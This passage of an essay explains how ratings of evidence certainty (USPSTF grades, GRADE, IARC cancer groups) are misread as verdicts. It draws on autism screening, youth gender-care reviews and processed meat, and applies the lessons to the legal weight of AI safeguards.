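The EU's code of practice and California's incident-reporting rules already give some AI safeguards legal weight, without requiring anyone to grade the evidence for them first. Other legal consequences are only possibilities, such as the White House accord becoming law. If courts compared developers' safety documents, as Casper and colleagues suggest, the industry's usual safeguards would become a test of whether a company had been careless.

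The four AI safeguards rated earlier would probably all get an I. If a government copied the US health mandate and required every safeguard with an A or B, the law would then require none of the four, however urgent the danger. If the government instead required every safeguard with a strong GRADE recommendation, some of them might qualify. But a panel that wanted a safeguard to be compulsory would then have a reason to call its recommendation strong, whatever the evidence.

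Leaving cost out of the grade would cause more problems for AI safeguards than it does for health insurance. An insurer can spread the cost of a screening test over millions of premiums, but a small company has to pay for its own safeguards. If the law required every safeguard graded B, a company with five employees would have to rent the $60,000 sealed-off environment from the earlier example or stop using AI agents.

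Companies that sell filters or audits would want a high grade, as Mylan did, while developers who have to buy them would want a lower one. The EU asks for "appropriate" safeguards, which gives lobbyists a less obvious target because no single grade triggers the duty. But developers and regulators then have to argue about what is appropriate in each case.

The waiting period would also need to change. A year gives insurers time to adjust their plans and the health secretary time to review a grade. AI developers may release several models in that time, so when the duty took effect, the evidence behind the grade might apply only to models that few people still used.

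## When a rating of evidence is taken for a verdict

Congress deliberately tied payment to the Task Force's grades, but readers often treat a rating as a verdict even when no law requires it. They may take low certainty to mean that a measure doesn't work, insufficient evidence to mean that experts advise against it, or strong evidence to mean that a danger is large.

### Low certainty read as "it doesn't work"

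Doctors treat some young people with gender dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between their sex and their sense of their gender) with puberty blockers, hormones or surgery. In 2025, a team at McMaster University in Canada published three systematic reviews of these treatments and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. In a 2024 review for RAND, *Interventions for Transgender and Gender-Expansive Youth*, Dopp, Peipert and colleagues had also rated the certainty of the evidence for every outcome as low or very low.

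The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), which stresses how weak this evidence is, funded the McMaster reviews. Mother Jones reports that states that banned the treatments for minors frequently cited SEGM's work. It also reports that Justice Clarence Thomas cited research by Gordon Guyatt, a founder of GRADE and co-author of the reviews, when the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban. The New York Sun's *Final Trump Administration Report Sharply Questions Benefits of Medical Gender Care* reports that just over half of US states now have such bans.

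In August 2025, Guyatt and four of his co-authors objected in a public statement. The journalist Jesse Singal's *The Disaster At McMaster, Part 1* reproduces most of it. They called it "unconscionable" to forbid clinicians to provide gender-affirming care, and "profoundly misguided" to cast care based on low-certainty evidence as bad care. They argued that many accepted treatments have no better evidence, and that clinicians should give patients' values particular weight when the evidence is weak. "Low-quality evidence doesn't mean it doesn't work. It means we don't know," Guyatt told the health news site Stat, in an interview quoted in The Advocate's *Coauthor of gender-affirming care reviews says they've been misused to justify bans*.

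He is right about what the rating means and right that weak evidence is common. Mother Jones cites a study in which only 10.6% of the American Academy of Pediatrics' treatment recommendations rested on the highest-quality evidence. Some of the other 89.4% may have rested on moderate-certainty evidence, so the figure doesn't show how many rested on low-certainty evidence.

A person can read the rating correctly and still favour restrictions. Clayton, who is affiliated with SEGM, accepts in *Gender-affirming hormone treatment for young people with gender dysphoria* that the McMaster reviewers could rule out neither benefit nor harm. She argues that very low certainty about benefit, combined with possible serious harm to sexual and reproductive function, supports offering hormones to adolescents only in clinical trials, as Swedish authorities have decided. She adds that the hormone review didn't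 cover fertility, cancer or regret, and that reliable studies of every design are missing, not only randomised trials. She also cites the revised Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics, which warns doctors against using unproven treatments indefinitely instead of studying them.

City Journal argues that doctors can anticipate harms such as infertility and bone loss from what they know about hormones and the body, even if systematic reviews find only low-certainty evidence of them. GRADE allows this kind of indirect evidence. A panel that was highly certain of serious harm but unsure of benefit could use one of GRADE's five exceptions to recommend strongly against the treatment. It would have to justify its certainty about harm separately, because the rating of the evidence for benefit can't establish that harm is likely.

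Supporters of the treatments can overstate the evidence too. Human Rights Watch's *We're Having the Wrong Fight Over Youth Gender-Affirming Care* (2026) objects to using uncertainty to justify bans, but also says randomised trials would be unethical because they would withhold care with "established benefits". The reviewers couldn't establish those benefits. Singal asks how the McMaster statement can refer to "medically necessary" care if nobody knows whether it works. Guyatt told Stat that patients' own accounts are "quite good evidence" of benefit, but GRADE reviewers would usually rate such accounts very low.

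An example with invented numbers shows why the rating can't settle the dispute. Suppose a treatment makes 60 of 100 patients better off and does lasting harm to 15. If a lasting harm counts twice as much as a benefit, the harms come to 30 and the benefits to 60, so the treatment is worthwhile. If a harm counts five times as much, the harms come to 75 and it isn't. A rating of low certainty means the true figures could be quite different from 60 and 15, so both answers are less reliable, but the rating is no guide to how heavily a harm should count.

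Guyatt conceded much of this to Stat. He said a ban would be reasonable for someone who put little or no value on patients' autonomy and a very high value on protecting the minority whom treatment would harm. He finds those values "extremely problematic".

A ban applies one set of values to every family, whereas individual decisions let each family use its own. The dispute is therefore partly about whether adolescents can make such a decision. Clayton notes that adults have a better capacity to consent. In Singal's interview transcript, *The Disaster At McMaster Part 2*, Guyatt says that a team of specialists should check whether each patient understands the limits of the evidence and is mature enough to decide. He admits he can't say whether any 14-year-old is mature enough. He told Stat that offering some treatments only in research has some appeal, but not if the studies had room for just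 1% of the people seeking care.

Medical bodies had already reached different recommendations from the same evidence, as Block (2023) described in the BMJ. Guyatt has criticised the World Professional Association for Transgender Health and the Endocrine Society for writing "we recommend" when the evidence is low-quality. A conditional recommendation for or against the treatment would have suited such evidence better.

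A company would misread a rating in the same way if it dropped its output filters because the evidence that they prevent attacks was rated very low certainty. The filters may still be preventing some attacks.

### Insufficient evidence read as advice against

In February 2016, the USPSTF gave an I to screening all young children for autism when neither parents nor doctors had raised a concern. At the top of its announcement, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Issues Final Recommendation Statement on Screening* (2016), it warned that the I "is not a recommendation against screening". The same day, Disability Scoop, a disability news site, ran the story under the headline *Federal Panel Rejects Universal Autism Screening* (2016). The article correctly explained that the panel knew too little about benefits and harms, but someone who read only the headline would have thought screening had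 got a D.

*Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* found that the tests accurately identify children with autism. Small studies also suggest that early treatment helps children whose families or doctors had already noticed a problem, but the review found no studies of treatment for children identified through screening. Despite this gap, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends screening every child at 18 and 24 months. The UK and Canadian screening bodies recommend against screening every child, and the Task Force made no recommendation either way.

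The Task Force's advice on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, also shows the difference. It recommended against screening in 1996 and 2004, then changed its rating to an I, as *No Recommendation Is (at Least Presently) the Best Recommendation* describes. Anyone who reads an I as advice against screening would think nothing had changed.

The Task Force has struggled with its I grade for a long time. In a paper on insufficient evidence, Task Force members wrote that some clinicians called the grade's old wording, that the evidence was "insufficient to recommend for or against" a service, "useless" or even "worse than useless". At a workshop in 2005, the Task Force considered "nuancing" the I by suggesting that clinicians lean for or against a service. It decided not to, because clinicians might then routinely offer services that do more harm than good.

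The same paper may help explain why people read an I as a no. The members suggest that sick patients need a decision about treatment, but that prevention is an extra for people who feel well, so not offering a service without evidence of net benefit is "perfectly acceptable". MDedge's *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* gives family doctors similar advice. It says an I is not a recommendation against a service, then tells busy doctors to be "very selective" about who gets a service with a C or an I. This is sensible time management, but it treats a service with a small known benefit the same as one with an unknown benefit.

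There is little evidence on what clinicians do after an I statement. In *A Qualitative Analysis of Pediatricians' Perspectives Regarding Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies*, 14 pediatricians generally said they followed the Academy's guidelines on screening all children for autism. The I statement doesn't seem to have stopped them, although 14 interviews can't show what most pediatricians do. Even explicit advice against a service may have a limited effect. After the Task Force recommended against PSA tests for men aged 75 and over in 2008, testing in that group fell only modestly, according to *Is Anyone Listening?*.

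Payers may react more strongly, since they can refuse to pay. In May 2009, Medicare declined to cover CT colonography, a scan that looks for bowel cancer, after the Task Force had found insufficient evidence for it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Differing views explain why Medicare rejected CT colonography* reports two explanations, the Task Force's influence and a new Medicare policy of requiring evidence on how well a procedure works in Medicare's own patients. If the second is right, Medicare may have understood the I rating correctly and wanted better evidence before it paid.

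An I rating can also prompt research, which is closer to what the Task Force intends. *Psychological Impact of Autism Screening on Caregivers* addresses one of the gaps the Task Force had named, the possible harm to families. Of 1,272 caregivers, 34.7% reported at least one negative feeling about screening, most often worry, and 86.2% reported at least one positive feeling. Most negative feelings were mild, and more than half of the affected caregivers said theirs lasted less than a day. The caregivers answered from memory, often more than a year later, so they may have forgotten some distress. The study also doesn't show whether screening helps children, so it wouldn't be enough by itself to change the I to a B.

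If a panel rates the evidence for incident reporting I, for insufficient, a company would misread that rating by leaving incident reporting out of its minimum standards. Doing nothing when evidence is insufficient is also much riskier for a company about to release a dangerous model than for a healthy patient.

### Strong evidence read as great danger

In October 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified processed meat such as bacon and sausages as "carcinogenic to humans". This put it in Group 1 with tobacco and asbestos. The agency had convened 22 experts, who considered more than 800 studies and concluded that processed meat causes bowel cancer.

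IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers published with the classification, gives estimates of the deaths.

| Exposure | IARC group | Estimated cancer deaths a year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco smoking | 1 | About 1 million |
| Air pollution | 1 | More than 200,000 |
| Diets high in processed meat | 1 | About 34,000 |
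| Diets high in red meat | 2A (probably carcinogenic) | 50,000, if red meat causes cancer |

Tobacco and processed meat are both in IARC's top group, but tobacco causes about 29 times as many cancer deaths. Red meat is in a lower group than processed meat but may cause more deaths. It would account for 50,000 deaths if its link with cancer is causal, compared with 34,000 for processed meat, so its expected toll is higher if the chance of a causal link is more than 68%. A health ministry that set its priorities by IARC group could therefore get the order wrong.

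The effect on one person is also fairly small. Eating 50 grams of processed meat every day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. If 50 of 1,000 people would otherwise get the disease (a round figure chosen for the example), 59 would get it on that diet.

Euronews (2015) reported that the classification confused consumers and the media on the day it came out. Dana Loomis, an IARC researcher, told the broadcaster that the groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not the level of risk. The confusion is understandable, because most lists with tobacco at the top rank dangers.

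The equivalent mistake with an AI safeguard would be to assume that "high certainty" means a large benefit. A developer might then feel well protected by the screen that blocks a fixed list of pathogen names, even though the evidence shows with high certainty that the screen does very little.

### Remedies for misreading

Besides renaming the I a statement, the Task Force began to publish four kinds of information about services with an I: how much suffering the service might prevent, what harm it might do, how much money and time it takes, and what other clinicians currently do. An I is not a recommendation for or against a service, so clinicians can use this information to decide whether to offer it. For example, the Task Force had found insufficient evidence for measuring adolescents' blood pressure, but its members noted that a doctor might do it anyway because it takes little effort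 during a routine check-up. They thought a doctor might decide against scanning a smoker for lung cancer because the scans produced many false alarms and the follow-up tests could be invasive.

The Task Force also produced a public guide on autism screening, which describes the I statement as "a call for more research". The "rejects" headline appeared despite the new name and the warning.

*ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, on a severe form of lung failure, uses a separate label, "in our practice statements", for questions with insufficient evidence. These statements describe what doctors currently do, and the panel didn't intend them as recommendations. They give doctors some guidance, but a hurried reader might easily mistake a description of normal practice for advice to follow it.

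The confusion arose even though IARC and the WHO published their explanations on the same day as the meat classification. The WHO wrote "not" in capitals when it said that the substances in Group 1 are not all equally dangerous. National agencies repeated the point, including Ireland's food safety regulator, the FSAI, in *IARC Report Red Meat Processed Meat and Cancer*.

The McMaster team had put a caution in the reviews themselves. In their paper on puberty blockers, they asked policymakers to be transparent about "which and whose values they are prioritizing". *Gender affirming hormone therapy doesn’t work*, an article from the Aristotle Foundation, a Canadian think tank, quotes this passage at length, but its title leaves out the caution. The later public statement was much blunter, but it came after a student campaign against the university's links with SEGM, and Singal suspects that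 bullying and professional threats influenced it. Guyatt told Mother Jones that he spoke out for several reasons, including what he considered the misuse of his research. SEGM replied that McMaster had produced no evidence that SEGM had misused the reviews. Cautions probably look more impartial when reviewers write them before anyone knows which side the results will help.

These cases don't prove that warnings are useless, because wrong headlines are easy to find and nobody records when a warning helps a reader understand a rating. A randomised trial could measure the effect by showing readers the same rating with or without the warning.

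In the experiments on climate reports, numbers helped most when they appeared right beside the words, so the size of an effect may also need to appear next to the rating. IARC could write "Group 1: causes bowel cancer; risk about 18% higher for each 50 grams eaten daily". An entry for output filters could read "very low certainty that they prevent attacks, because nobody has counted attacks; likely to block most known attack prompts". Anyone quoting only "very low certainty" would then have to leave out the rest of the sentence.
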